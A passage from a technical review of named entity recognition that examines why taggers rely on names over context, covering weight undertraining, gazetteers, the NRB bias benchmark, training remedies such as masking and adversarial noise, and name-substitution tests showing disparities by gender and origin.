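| CoNLL-2003, Test B | 32.4% | 2.6% |
| Wikipedia | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| MUC-6, training | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| MUC-6, test | 0.0% | 35.1% |

Almost a third of the organisations in CoNLL Test B are in sports scores, so a model gains a lot on that benchmark by learning that a name followed by a number is a team. The context-only tagger evidently learned a similar pattern. In a row of a football league table, "___ Vigo 15 5 5 5 17 17 20", it correctly treated the missing word, *Celta*, as part of an organisation, while the human annotators thought it was not part of a name. The pattern is useless on Wikipedia text and can mislead elsewhere, for example in a list of snowfall by town, such as "Leeds 4 York 2". In MUC-6, honorifics explain so many of the person labels that a model trained on it may give little weight to other evidence for people. This is a problem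 on Wikipedia or Reuters text, where most people are mentioned without an honorific.

Sports reports also use a city's name to mean its team, so *Philadelphia* is often an organisation in CoNLL-2003. The word-only GloVe classifier had learned this, but people who saw the same words without sentences had not. Of the 146 words that the classifier labelled correctly, people got 116 right. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the other 30 to the peculiarities of the dataset. The same habit also led the classifier to make some errors. People correctly labelled 16 of the 54 words it got wrong, including some city names that did refer to the city.

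A feature like this can point to different types in different corpora. In general news, *Philadelphia* is good evidence for a location, so a weight that fits the sports pages will be wrong there, even if the training data was large and flawlessly annotated. Differences between annotation schemes have a similar effect. Ghaddar and Langlais cite Chiu and Nichols's finding that names in their gazetteer of locations often also match lists of geo-political entities, facilities or nationalities, which OntoNotes treats as separate types. A match that is clear evidence for a location under the CoNLL-2003 scheme is therefore ambiguous under the OntoNotes one. Capitalisation is also much less useful as evidence in text that people type without capitals.

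Other features usually point to the right type but mislead the model on a particular mention, such as the verb *said* in the Torvik sentence or *Smith* in *Smith Tower*. Their weights correctly reflect how the words normally behave, so no amount of training data would remove the error. A model can avoid it only if other evidence in the sentence outweighs the misleading feature.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that NER systems may make so little use of context because it can mislead. In their human study, they say, context led to a wrong answer about as often as to a right one, so a system that understands little of the sentence does better to rely on the word itself. Another possible explanation is the slope of the log-likelihood. In the invented training data, "flight to" never points to the wrong type, yet its weight stays low if the names already account for the labels. Both explanations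 can be true. Giving context more weight would cause new errors where it is unreliable, but would help with unseen names where it is reliable and underweighted.

### Weight undertraining

In *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) study what happens when a few strong features keep the weights of many weaker ones low. Their first illustration is a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in the 1990s to steer a vehicle along a dirt road. The vehicle drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. The network steered mainly by a ditch, which had always been on the right in training and was on the left after the vehicle turned round. It also had features for the edges of the road, but the edges were hard to detect, and the ditch had made them unnecessary during training.

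Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. The correct answer depended on the sum of ten random numbers, each of which was weak evidence. An eleventh feature was that sum multiplied by a constant α, plus a little noise. For each of several values of α, they trained a regularised logistic regression model on 1,000 examples, tested it with and without the eleventh feature, and averaged the results over 100 datasets. Removing the feature made no difference when α was small but sharply reduced accuracy when α was large, even though the ten weak features still contained the same information.

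The penalty on squared weights helps explain this. Ignoring the noise, a single weight of 1/α on the strong feature produces the same output as a weight of 1 on each of the ten weak ones. With α = 2, the squares add up to 0.25 instead of 10, so the penalty strongly favours the single feature. An unseen name resembles the test without the eleventh feature, because the model loses its strongest evidence and must rely on weights that training left small.

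To see whether the same thing happens in NER, Sutton and colleagues trained two CRFs on CoNLL-2003. Both had the same basic features, namely the identity of the word and its neighbours and a set of tests for capitals, digits and punctuation. One model also had features for the letters inside words. The other had lists of people, places and companies. They then combined the models, a method they call feature bagging, and compared the result with ordinary CRFs:

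| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| One CRF, basic features only | 81.52 |
| One CRF, all features | 85.45 |
| Two CRFs trained separately, then combined | 86.61 |

The improvement of 1.16 points is statistically significant and removes about 8% of the remaining error. Three other ways of combining the models scored between 86.42 and 86.58, so the choice of method matters little.

The best version multiplies the two models' probabilities after raising each to a power:

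$$p(Y \mid X) \propto p_1(Y \mid X)^{\alpha_1}\, p_2(Y \mid X)^{\alpha_2}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

Each CRF is the exponential of a weighted sum, so this product is also a CRF, whose weights are averages of the original ones. Ordinary training on all the features could have found these weights, but it found worse ones. All the models scored 99.9 on the training data, so there was almost no basis in the training labels for choosing one set of weights over another. The same is true of the choice between *c* = 0 and *c* = 3.6 in the flight example.

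Sutton and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from better-trained weak features and probably not from less overfitting, since the combined model fits the training data as closely as the others. That reasoning is not conclusive, because averaging several models often improves accuracy on new data even if each fits its training data perfectly, and they acknowledge that undertraining can count as a kind of overfitting. The experiment shows a benefit from separating spelling from lists. Because both of their models included the word's identity and its neighbours, it doesn't test whether separating names from contexts would help with unseen names.

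### What a gazetteer can do to the context

A gazetteer feature can weaken the context more than any individual name does, because a single weight covers every name on the list. Suppose the flight model gets a list that contains all *n* place names from its training data. The weights of the context, the list and the name now have to add up to 4 together, and the sum of squares is smallest when the context and the list each have a weight of 4*n*/(2*n* + 1). With nine names, the weight of "flight to" drops from 3.6 to 1.9. The probability of a correct label in the Torvik sentence changes as follows:

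| Name in the sentence | Without a gazetteer | With a gazetteer |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Unseen, on the list | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Unseen, not on the list | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The gazetteer slightly improves recognition of the names it contains but seriously harms recognition of the names it lacks. The example understates the benefit, because a listed name in a sentence with no useful context would gain 1.9 toward location where it previously had nothing. Whether a gazetteer helps overall therefore depends on how many of the unseen names it contains and how often their contexts are informative.

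Several researchers have reported this harm in practice. Xu and Sarikaya (2014), in *Targeted Feature Dropout for Robust Slot Filling in Natural Language Understanding*, studied slot filling, a related task in which a system picks out details such as a destination from a user's request. They found that features for the current word and for dictionaries swamp the contextual features of a CRF. They consider this especially dangerous when there is little training data and the dictionaries lack many of the entities in the test data, the case in the last row of the table. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Drop-out Conditional Random Fields for Twitter with Huge Mined Gazetteer*, describe the same side effect with very large lists and tweets. Andrew Smith and Miles Osborne (2006) also ran experiments on CoNLL-2003, training the list features in a separate model. Sutton and colleagues describe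 their method as a product of models like the one above.

### Evidence that gazetteers help

However, there is a good deal of evidence that lists of names raise scores, even in a CRF with all its features trained together. *A Study of the Importance of External Knowledge* (Seyler, Dembelova and colleagues, 2018) starts with features from the text alone and adds outside knowledge in three steps. The first step adds features from a list of more than 20 million names. The second adds features, including 30 gazetteers, from a knowledge base, which is a large database of facts about entities. The third identifies the entities in a document and uses their other known names to find more mentions in it.

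F1 rose with every step on both CoNLL-2003 and MUC-7, and the group with the gazetteers produced the largest increase. On MUC-7, F1 rose by almost 10 points in total, and from 78.7 to 94.3 for persons. On CoNLL-2003, F1 for organisations rose from 80.9 to 89.3. Far more of the test names are unseen in MUC-7 than in CoNLL-2003, so lists seem to help most when the training data covers few of the test names. But both corpora consist of news from the 1990s, and the knowledge base was compiled later from Wikipedia, so it probably contained many of the test names. This is the favourable case in the flight example.

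Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *The Utility and Interplay of Gazetteers and Entity Segmentation*, tested gazetteers in a neural tagger, a BiLSTM-CRF. They used about three million names and marked each word with the entity types in whose names it occurs. Their four test sets were CoNLL-2003, the conversations in OntoNotes and two collections of tweets, the Broad Twitter Corpus and the Temporal Twitter Corpus. For the latter they trained on tweets from 2014 and tested on tweets from 2019. The table shows F1 without and with the gazetteer:

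| Test set | Test names seen in training | GloVe and letter-based vectors | The same plus ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes conversations | 75% | 78.0 / 78.2 | 80.7 / 80.9 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 63% | 90.6 / 90.6 | 91.7 / 91.7 |
| Broad Twitter Corpus | 46% | 72.8 / 73.6 | 73.8 / 74.7 |
| Temporal Twitter Corpus | 22% | 57.2 / 58.4 | 64.9 / 66.2 |

The average gain is about 0.6 points. The two Twitter collections, which have the fewest names seen in training, gain the most, and CoNLL-2003 gains nothing. Agarwal and Nenkova attribute the difference to ambiguity, since many words in CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes occur in names of several types, but their counts give this explanation little support. About 60% of the gazetteer words in CoNLL-2003 and in both Twitter collections have more than one type, as do 66% of those in OntoNotes. The share of names seen in training fits the results better, though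 four test sets are too few to be sure.

A gazetteer may also help a tagger find names without helping it choose their types. When Agarwal and Nenkova removed the types and marked only whether a word was in the gazetteer, the average gain rose from 0.56 to 1.03 points with the simpler vectors but fell from 0.60 to 0.17 with ELMo. The type information was therefore slightly harmful overall for the simpler tagger. One likely reason, which Ghaddar and Langlais point out, is that a yes-or-no feature records that *France* can be a person, an organisation or a location, but not that it nearly always means the country.

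Their own measure of how well a word fits each entity type does record such preferences. Adding it raised the F1 of a neural tagger from 90.5 to 91.7 on CoNLL-2003 and from 86.6 to 88.0 on OntoNotes. The measure also covers ordinary words, such as *directed*, which has a high similarity to both director and film. A gazetteer has no such evidence about context, so some of the gain may come from better contextual features.

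Agarwal and Nenkova cite work by Liu and colleagues (2019), who gave a neural tagger a separate network trained on gazetteer entries. The tagger improved most on names missing from both the training data and the pretraining text. In other work from the same year, adding gazetteer entries to the training data as examples without context made the overall results much worse. In such examples, only the features of the name can explain the label, and the mix of labels differs from that of real sentences.

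These results are consistent with the reports of undertraining. Lists can raise the average score while lowering accuracy on unlisted names, as in the flight example. The single CRF in the experiment by Sutton and colleagues also gained almost four points from the extra features, and the combined model gained another. Seyler and colleagues, like Agarwal and Nenkova, report averages over listed and unlisted names. The benefit of gazetteers is therefore well established, but the evidence that they harm accuracy on unlisted names comes mainly from the behaviour of CRFs and from the mathematics.

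### Remedies at the level of features

The remedies in this group are meant to leave more weight on evidence that unseen names also have. One way is to penalise the weights of names more heavily than the weight of the context. In the flight example, if the penalty on a name's weight is nine times the penalty on the context's, "flight to" gets a weight of 3.6 from a single name, the same as it gets from nine different names when the penalties are equal. A stronger penalty on all weights makes them smaller without changing their ratio, because the context has *n* times the weight of a name whatever the value of μ.

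Training a separate model on each group of features ensures that every group gets some weight. If one model is trained only on the names and another only on the contexts, each has to reach a weight of 4 by itself, and averaging them equally gives 2 to the name and 2 to the context. That is a clear improvement when joint training would give the context no weight. But if nine names share the context and occur nowhere else, joint training gives the context 3.6, and averaging would make the result worse by lowering that to 2. The right grouping depends on which features compete, and Sutton and colleagues chose theirs by hand, from experience with the dataset.

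Feature dropout switches off some of the features at random during training. When the name's feature is off, the model can fit the label only by raising the weight of the context. Wang, Wang and colleagues show in *Feature Noising for Log-linear Structured Prediction* that such noise acts as a penalty on the weights. They approximate this penalty with a formula instead of generating noisy data. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *Dropout Learning and Feature Noising*, the penalty is roughly the usual one on squared weights, applied after rescaling each feature by an estimate of how much information the data contains about its weight.

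The rescaling lightens the penalty on rarely active features, and a particular name is usually rarer than a common context. Dropping every feature equally often may therefore do little to increase the contribution of context. Xu and Sarikaya intend their dropout to boost that contribution, and Yang and colleagues use a dropout CRF to counter the effect of their huge gazetteers.

Another method gives the model practice with unfamiliar words by replacing some training words with a single symbol. Rahman and Ng (2011), in *Narrowing the Modeling Gap*, used it in coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. They randomly chose 10% of the common-noun mentions in the training text and replaced them, along with every other mention with the same string, with the label UNSEEN. At test time, they gave the same label to every mention whose string was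 not in the training data. They also removed nearly all other features of an UNSEEN mention, because they expected those features to lead to wrong generalisations. With the complete set of word-based features, one of their models scored 63.8 on a standard coreference measure, against 59.7 with conventional features, but the two feature sets differ in much more than the symbol.

For NER, a developer could replace rare names in the same way. If the symbol stands for people, places and organisations alike, its weight toward any one type stays small, so nearly all of the 4 has to come from "flight to". *Torvik*, which becomes UNSEEN at test time, would then score almost as well as a seen name. It would be safer to replace only the feature for the word's identity and keep those for its endings, capitals and shape, because an unseen name's spelling is often good evidence of its type.

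Dropout and the UNSEEN symbol both strengthen every contextual feature, including the misleading ones. If the model can no longer use *Hansen* to recognise a person, the weight of *said* has to rise, which pushes the model harder toward the wrong type for *Torvik*. A model trained this way on CoNLL-2003 would probably also rely more on sports scores. These methods suit text where contexts are more reliable than names, but they cannot correct a context whose meaning has changed. Masking and adversarial training apply the same idea to neural networks, with the same risk.

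### How far the argument applies to neural networks

The part of the argument about observed and expected counts carries over without change. Many neural taggers end in a CRF, and the network below it computes a score φ for each label *k* at each position *t*. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) derives the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that score:

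$$\frac{\partial \log p(Y \mid X)}{\partial \phi_t^k} = \delta(y_t = k) - p(y_t = k \mid X)$$

The term δ is 1 if *k* is the annotated label and 0 otherwise. The difference is the error signal from which the network learns. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the signal for that label is 0.01, whether the probability comes from the name or the context. A tagger without a CRF, such as the usual version of BERT, has the same kind of error signal when it trains on the log-likelihood. With either kind of tagger, the network therefore learns little from the context of a name that is easy to recognise.

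The exact division of weight between name and context does not carry over to neural networks, because it depends on each name having its own weight. A network represents names by embeddings or pieces that other names share, so training on *London* can also raise the location score for *Torvik*. A network can also learn to use the context mainly when the name is unfamiliar, rather than always adding up the evidence from both. A CRF can do this only if somebody writes a feature for that combination. A pretrained network already represents many contexts before it sees any annotated names, so it doesn't have to learn them from scratch during fine-tuning.

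Experiments with neural models broadly support this argument. A small error signal could explain why, in Ma and colleagues' tests, extra CoNLL-2003 examples helped with unfamiliar names only if the context was more informative than the name. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a further cause in BERT, whose attention weights across a sentence must add up to a fixed total. If the current word receives most of that total, little remains for the context. They propose reducing the current word's influence in a few randomly chosen training examples, which amounts to targeted dropout for a network without a separate feature for the name.

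## Names that suggest the wrong type: tests and training remedies

In "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", the context shows that *Obama* is a place, even to a reader who has never heard of the Japanese city. A tagger that has learned *Obama* as a person may still label it as one. Ghaddar and colleagues use this example to illustrate name regularity bias, which means labelling a mention from its name when the context shows another type. In the Torvik example, a word in the context misled the model, but here the context would correct the error if the model gave it enough weight.

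If a name appears in the training data only as a president's, a mention of a city with the same name is what Tu and Lignos call an Unseen-Type mention. The bias towards the type seen in training can also affect names that never occur in training but resemble names of another type.

Researchers noticed such errors long before BERT. In *The Web is not a PERSON, Berners-Lee is not an ORGANIZATION*, Krovetz, Deane and Madnani (2011) report that Stanford's tagger labelled *Berners-Lee* correctly as a person and then, later in the same article, as an organisation. They wrote a short test text with pairs such as *Bill Clinton* and *Clinton, Michigan*. Ghaddar and colleagues' test set is much larger and consists of real sentences.

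### Building NRB and its control set

To build the test set, called NRB, Ghaddar and colleagues started with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that a term can refer to. The page for *Bromwich* links to the place West Bromwich, its football club and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich. They looked up the type of each article's subject in Freebase, a database of facts, and kept persons, locations and organisations. They assumed that the term has the same type throughout an article, so *Bromwich* in the article on Kenny Bromwich counts as a person.

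They then used two taggers to select sentences. Stanford's tagger had to give the term the wrong type with a confidence above 0.85. A second tagger, which used only the context, had to give the correct type a probability at least 0.25 higher than any other type. In "Bromwich made his NRL debut for the Melbourne Storm", Stanford's tagger labelled "Bromwich" as an organisation with a confidence of 0.97, while the context tagger gave "person" a probability of 0.58 and "organisation" 0.30.

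To build the context tagger, they ran Stanford's tagger over all of Wikipedia, replaced each name it found with its type, and trained a language model on sequences of five words. To classify a name, the context tagger substitutes each type for it and compares the probabilities of the resulting sentences. For the Obama sentence, the probabilities are 0.61 for a location, 0.28 for an organisation and 0.11 for a person.

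Every term is a single capitalised word, so its boundaries are easy to find. A human checker removed 1.3% of the sentences, leaving 5,275 with one annotated mention each.

A low score on NRB might just mean that a model trained on news does badly on Wikipedia. To check this, Ghaddar and colleagues collected a control set called WTS (short for "witness"), with 5,192 Wikipedia sentences that contain the same terms. Both taggers labelled these terms correctly, but the context tagger's scores for its top two types were less than 0.1 apart. The name therefore suggests the correct type in WTS, while the context gives little evidence of the type, as in a sentence about Obama the president.

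### Similar benchmark scores, very different NRB scores

Ghaddar and colleagues trained five models on CoNLL-2003 and again on OntoNotes. The first three in the table are BiLSTM-CRFs with different pretrained word vectors, and the last two are fine-tuned SpanBERT models, a variant of BERT. All figures are F1 scores.

| Model | CoNLL test | NRB | WTS | NRB, trained on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
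| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 | 33.7 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 | 34.3 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 | 43.1 |
| BERT-base | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 | 75.3 |
| BERT-large | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 | 75.4 |

Flair-LSTM and BERT-large score almost the same on the CoNLL test but 48 points apart on NRB. The standard benchmark is evidently a poor measure of how well a model uses context when the name is misleading. The models found the boundaries of more than 99% of the NRB mentions, so nearly all the errors are wrong types.

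The high WTS scores rule out a general failure on Wikipedia text or on these terms. They do not show that the models can use Wikipedia contexts, because a model that always labelled *Obama* as a person would also score well on WTS. Some of the NRB errors may therefore come from contexts that are rare in news, a problem that the context-only BiLSTM-CRF also had on Wikipedia.

The selection method also affects the scores. NRB contains only sentences that Stanford's tagger gets wrong, and these make up about 1.2% of the 440,000 matching mentions the tagger found. A score of 75.6 therefore doesn't mean BERT mislabels a quarter of ambiguous names in ordinary text. Models that resemble Stanford's tagger are likely to share its mistakes, and the three weakest models end in a CRF, as it does. If Ghaddar and colleagues had selected BERT's confident errors instead, BERT would have scored lower, and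 the gap might have been smaller.

Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), in *Named Entity Recognition*, avoided this problem by classifying the errors of five models on the ordinary CoNLL-2003 test set. Their category of general ambiguity covers words used in an unusual sense, such as *Pace* as a surname. Stanford's tagger made 219 such errors, Flair 101 and BERT 94. Flair and BERT are nearly equal, which suggests that the gap between them on NRB is larger than it would be in news text. But the category also includes names whose type is unclear from the sentence alone, as in "Pace outdistanced three senior finalists".

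### Why fine-tuned BERT does better

Ghaddar and colleagues attribute BERT's advantage to its pretraining, in which the network must use context to predict hidden words. They think the network keeps much of this reliance on context after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning makes few passes over the data and changes the weights only slightly.

They reached this explanation by ruling out others. BERT-LSTM and BERT-base both start from BERT but are 37 points apart on NRB, so better input vectors cannot explain the gap. Model size does not explain it either, because enlarging ELMo-LSTM made it perform worse, while a BERT model with only four layers still scored 52. The ability to connect distant words should not matter much, because the evidence in NRB is within two to four words of the name. They also fine-tuned BERT from random weights, keeping only the pretrained embedding layer. Its NRB score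 fell into the range of the recurrent models, and its scores on the standard benchmarks fell by 12 to 15%.

The last experiment is good evidence that pretraining matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the hidden-word task. Doing so would require a network of the same design pretrained on the same text with another task, such as predicting the next word. BERT had also trained on Wikipedia, the source of NRB, and may have seen some of the test sentences. That exposure is not enough for a high score, though, since BERT-LSTM had it too and scored only 38.

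### Masking, freezing and noise

Ghaddar and colleagues tested three changes to training, none of which needs extra data. Two apply only to names with at least three ordinary words before or after them, because the evidence for the name's type has to come from the context. About 35% of names in the CoNLL-2003 training data meet this condition.

**Masking** adds a copy of the training sentence that replaces the name with BERT's symbol for a hidden word but keeps the correct label. The model then has to infer the label from the context.

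**Freezing** keeps the lower half of BERT, including the embedding layer, unchanged during fine-tuning to preserve what the network learned about context in pretraining.

**Adversarial noise** makes a name suggest the wrong type. In each pass over the training data, the method selects each eligible name with probability λ and randomly picks a wrong type for it, such as person for *New York*. It then adds a learned "location to person" vector to the input vector of each word in the name. With three types, there are six such vectors, one for each switch.

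The network has two output layers. The main one has to predict the true type, location, and its errors train the ordinary model. The other has to predict the false type, and its errors train only the noise vectors and that layer itself:

$$L_{\text{noisy}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(y'_i \neq y_i)\,\mathrm{CE}(f'_i, y'_i)$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the true label of word *i*, *y′<sub>i</sub>* is the false one and *f′<sub>i</sub>* is the second layer's prediction. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, and the indicator 𝟙 limits the sum to words with a false label. Training adjusts the noise vectors to make *New York* look like a person, whereas feature dropout only removes the evidence that the name provides. The main model can then find the true type reliably only from the context.

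Ghaddar and colleagues set λ to 0.8 because that value worked best on the ordinary development sets. They used NRB only to test the finished models. The table shows the results for BERT-large.

| Training | CoNLL test | NRB | WTS | OntoNotes test | NRB, trained on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 | 89.9 | 75.4 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 | 89.8 | 77.3 |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 | 89.9 | 79.8 |
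| Noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 90.1 | 85.8 |
| **All three** | **92.8** | **89.7** | **97.9** | **89.9** | **88.8** |

Together, the remedies close more than half the gap between BERT's NRB score and a perfect score, without changing its CoNLL test score. Noise helps the most. With masking and noise, ELMo-LSTM improves from 31.7 to 45.7 on NRB, still far below ordinary BERT. Its WTS score falls from 98.2 to 96.8, but some loss is expected there because relying on the name helps in those sentences.

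The remedies suit NRB particularly well because they train the model on names with plenty of nearby context, which every NRB sentence has. Results were more modest on a harder test, in which Ghaddar and colleagues swapped names between types throughout the CoNLL-2003 test set. The three remedies raised BERT-large from 25.5 to 38.6 on this test. No tagger was used to select those sentences, but many of them, like the random-string tests of Lin and colleagues, lack enough evidence to determine a name's type.

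### Small training sets and other languages

The remedies also raised NRB scores when Ghaddar and colleagues trained BERT-large on only 100 to 2,000 sentences, and noise again helped most. These taggers were weak, with F1 scores on the CoNLL test of 14 after training on 100 sentences and 45 after 2,000. The remedies changed those CoNLL scores by no more than half a point.

Giving a model annotated sentences along with the text to be labelled may instead increase its reliance on names. In *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022), these sentences brought large gains on WTS, where the name suggests the correct type, when there were few training examples. The study concludes that they help the model exploit names rather than context.

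Ghaddar and colleagues machine-translated NRB into seven other languages. They translated each sentence back into English and discarded it if the result differed too much from the original, which removed between 19% (Danish) and 53% (Finnish) of the sentences. The table shows F1 for fine-tuned BERT models before and after adding all three remedies.

| Language | NRB | Ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
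| German | 64.0 → 73.3 | 83.8 → 83.2 |
| Spanish | 72.3 → 81.6 | 88.0 → 87.4 |
| Dutch | 56.1 → 63.6 | 91.8 → 91.2 |
| Finnish | 64.6 → 67.4 | 91.3 → 89.8 |
| Danish | 56.6 → 63.1 | 83.6 → 82.3 |
| Croatian | 54.7 → 59.6 | 89.7 → 88.8 |
| Afrikaans | 54.3 → 64.2 | 80.4 → 79.4 |

The bias clearly extends beyond English, though the names are ones that misled an English tagger. Ghaddar and colleagues describe the losses on the ordinary test sets as statistically insignificant overall. But the score falls in all seven languages, which would be unlikely if the remedies did no harm.

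### Replacing the names in a test set

Another test for reliance on names keeps the sentences and replaces each name with another of the same type. If a model uses the context well, its score should barely change. Unlike NRB, this test mixes misleading names with merely unfamiliar ones, and a replacement may not suit its sentence.

Stanislawek and colleagues replaced names by hand with others that fitted the context, such as *Deportivo La Coruña* for *Atlético*. F1 fell for all five models, including by 1.9 points for Flair, 3.8 for BERT and 6.8 for an older BiLSTM-CRF.

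In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with the same name, then repeated this for each name they tested. They used 20 typical names from each of the 15 most populous countries, plus a "difficult" American group of Native American names, African American names, and names that look like places or ordinary words. The table shows average word-level F1 on person names.

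| Names in the test set | BiLSTM-CRF, words only | BiLSTM-CRF, words and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| American, common | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Indian | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopian | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| American, difficult | 90.2 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

Common American names were easier than the original ones, but Vietnamese names lowered every model's score by at least eight points. The hardest individual names look like something other than a person's name. The word-based tagger scored 37.8 when *Trinity Washington* replaced every person's name, and 37.9 when the replacement was *My On*, a Vietnamese name that looks like two English words. BERT did worse than both older taggers on Ethiopian names, perhaps because this version of BERT ignored capital letters.

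When the researchers also replaced the names of places and organisations, BERT's F1 on all types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. The word-based tagger's F1 fell from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6 respectively. This tagger labelled *Hari Bhoomi* as a person in "the Italian newspaper Hari Bhoomi", although the word "newspaper" shows that it is not one.

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, ran similar tests on three widely used taggers trained on OntoNotes. Software generated most of the replacement names. The table gives F1 on the entity type whose names they replaced.

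| Names in the test set | Stanza | spaCy | SparkNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, original | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| Persons, all called *Dodo* | 93.0 | 91.5 | 83.0 |
| Persons, American names | 88.2 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| Persons, Thai women's names | 80.8 | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Geo-political entities, original | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Geo-political entities, Irish names | 68.4 | 73.5 | 68.8 |

Stanza's performance hardly drops when every person's name is replaced with *Dodo*, so a strange name does not always cause errors. Performance falls much more when place names are replaced with Irish ones. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that this reflects memorisation, because more of the words in place names also occur in the training data. Another possible cause is poor fit, since geo-political entities include countries, and an Irish town is an odd replacement for a country in a sentence about foreign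 policy.

### Training on substituted names

The same substitution can produce extra training data. A developer replaces *Berlin* in "Berlin is wonderful in the winter" with *Iceland*, another location from the training set, and keeps the label. Each context then appears with more names, which would increase the context's weight in the simplified CRF example.

Ghaddar and colleagues cite two 2020 studies, by Zeng and colleagues and by Dai and Adel, in which substitution improved biomedical NER when training data was scarce. Zeng and colleagues kept a new sentence only if a tagger trained on the original data already labelled the new name correctly. This filter removes bad replacements, but probably also many of the sentences in which a name misleads the tagger, and those would be the most useful for reducing name regularity bias.

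Wang, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *MINER*, go further by training the model to represent the original and the substituted name in similar ways. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the sentence about Berlin, *x*<sub>2</sub> the one about Iceland, and *z*<sub>1</sub> the model's vector for *Berlin*. The information that *z*<sub>1</sub> carries about its sentence has two parts:

$$I(x_1; z_1) = I(z_1; x_2) + I(x_1; z_1 \mid x_2)$$

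The first term is the information that the Iceland sentence also provides, including the context and whatever the two names have in common as locations. The second is the information specific to *Berlin*. MINER's training increases the first term and reduces the second.

The method increases the shared part by rewarding the model when its vector for *Berlin* matches the one for *Iceland* better than those from other examples. It reduces the specific part by penalising differences between the probability distributions from which the model draws the two vectors. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a weighted term for each aim. The model can still use a name's form, provided it represents different clues to the same entity type in a similar way.

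The table compares F1 for the same basic tagger with three kinds of training:

| Test set | Unseen names | Ordinary training | Substituted names added | MINER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT 2017 | 100% | 51.8 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 77% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| Tweets | 62% | 71.6 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CoNLL-2003 with misspelt names | 71% | 81.8 | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| CoNLL-2003 with unseen names | 96% | 64.4 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

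MINER's gain is almost 14 points on the last test set, which was created by replacing names, much as MINER does in training. On the three sets of natural text, the gain is between 2.7 and 3.7 points, which is a better guide to what a user could expect. On those three sets, using both added terms gives a larger gain than using either alone. None of the five sets was created by selecting contexts that contradict the name, so the results show better recognition of unseen names but do not measure name regularity bias directly.

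Replacing names in training data does not always help. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a tagger for personal information whose developers tried replacing organisation names in half of the sampled training examples, but kept the original names in that training recipe. The article reports signs that the model relied partly on memorised organisation names, but adds that replacements can fit their sentences badly. The developers also trained a model to generate suitable names from the sentence, and some of these names still had the wrong type.

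### Large language models

Pham and colleagues found a similar bias in current language models with rare names such as *Adomite*, but unlike the sentences in NRB, their texts are mostly ambiguous about the type. Some of the texts for names resembling places do give a clue, by referring to the named person as "she". The twelve models recognised between 80% and 98% of the names resembling places as people, but only 3% to 61% of those resembling minerals. This suggests that a clear clue in the context often helps, although the names and texts differ in other ways too. A clue does not always help, since one failure involved a woman called *Italys* in a text that used "she".

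Pham and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by changing the prompt. They first added an instruction to consider that an unusual word might be a name, then a solved example about Italys.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With warning | With warning and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 82% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84% | 84% | 87% |

The figures are the share of rare names recognised. The warning alone has little effect. Because the example closely resembles the test texts, Pham and colleagues treat the last column as a rough upper limit. A developer would rarely know in advance which kind of name causes trouble.

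Fine-tuning a newer model does not remove the problem either. In *Padārtha*, fine-tuned language models often gave an ambiguous Sanskrit name its most common label when the context required another.

### Gender, origin and rarity

Name regularity bias affects some groups of people more than others. In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) tested five taggers on American baby names from 1880 to 2018. They put each name into nine short templates, including "[Name] is a person". The taggers generally missed more female names than male ones. Flair labelled *Charlotte*, *Sofia*, *Victoria* and *Madison* as locations even in that template.

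A group could have a higher error rate just because more of its names are rare. To allow for this, Mehrabi and colleagues also weighted each error by the number of babies given that name that year. Women's names still had higher error rates, so rarity in the population cannot be the whole explanation. *Charlotte* was among the ten most popular girls' names in 2018, but it is also a city.

Rarity in the training data is a separate issue. Women's names make up 62% of the distinct names in the birth records but only 42% of those that also occur in the CoNLL-2003 training data. By these counts, a male name is more than twice as likely as a female one to occur there, so the taggers had less chance to learn women's names as persons.

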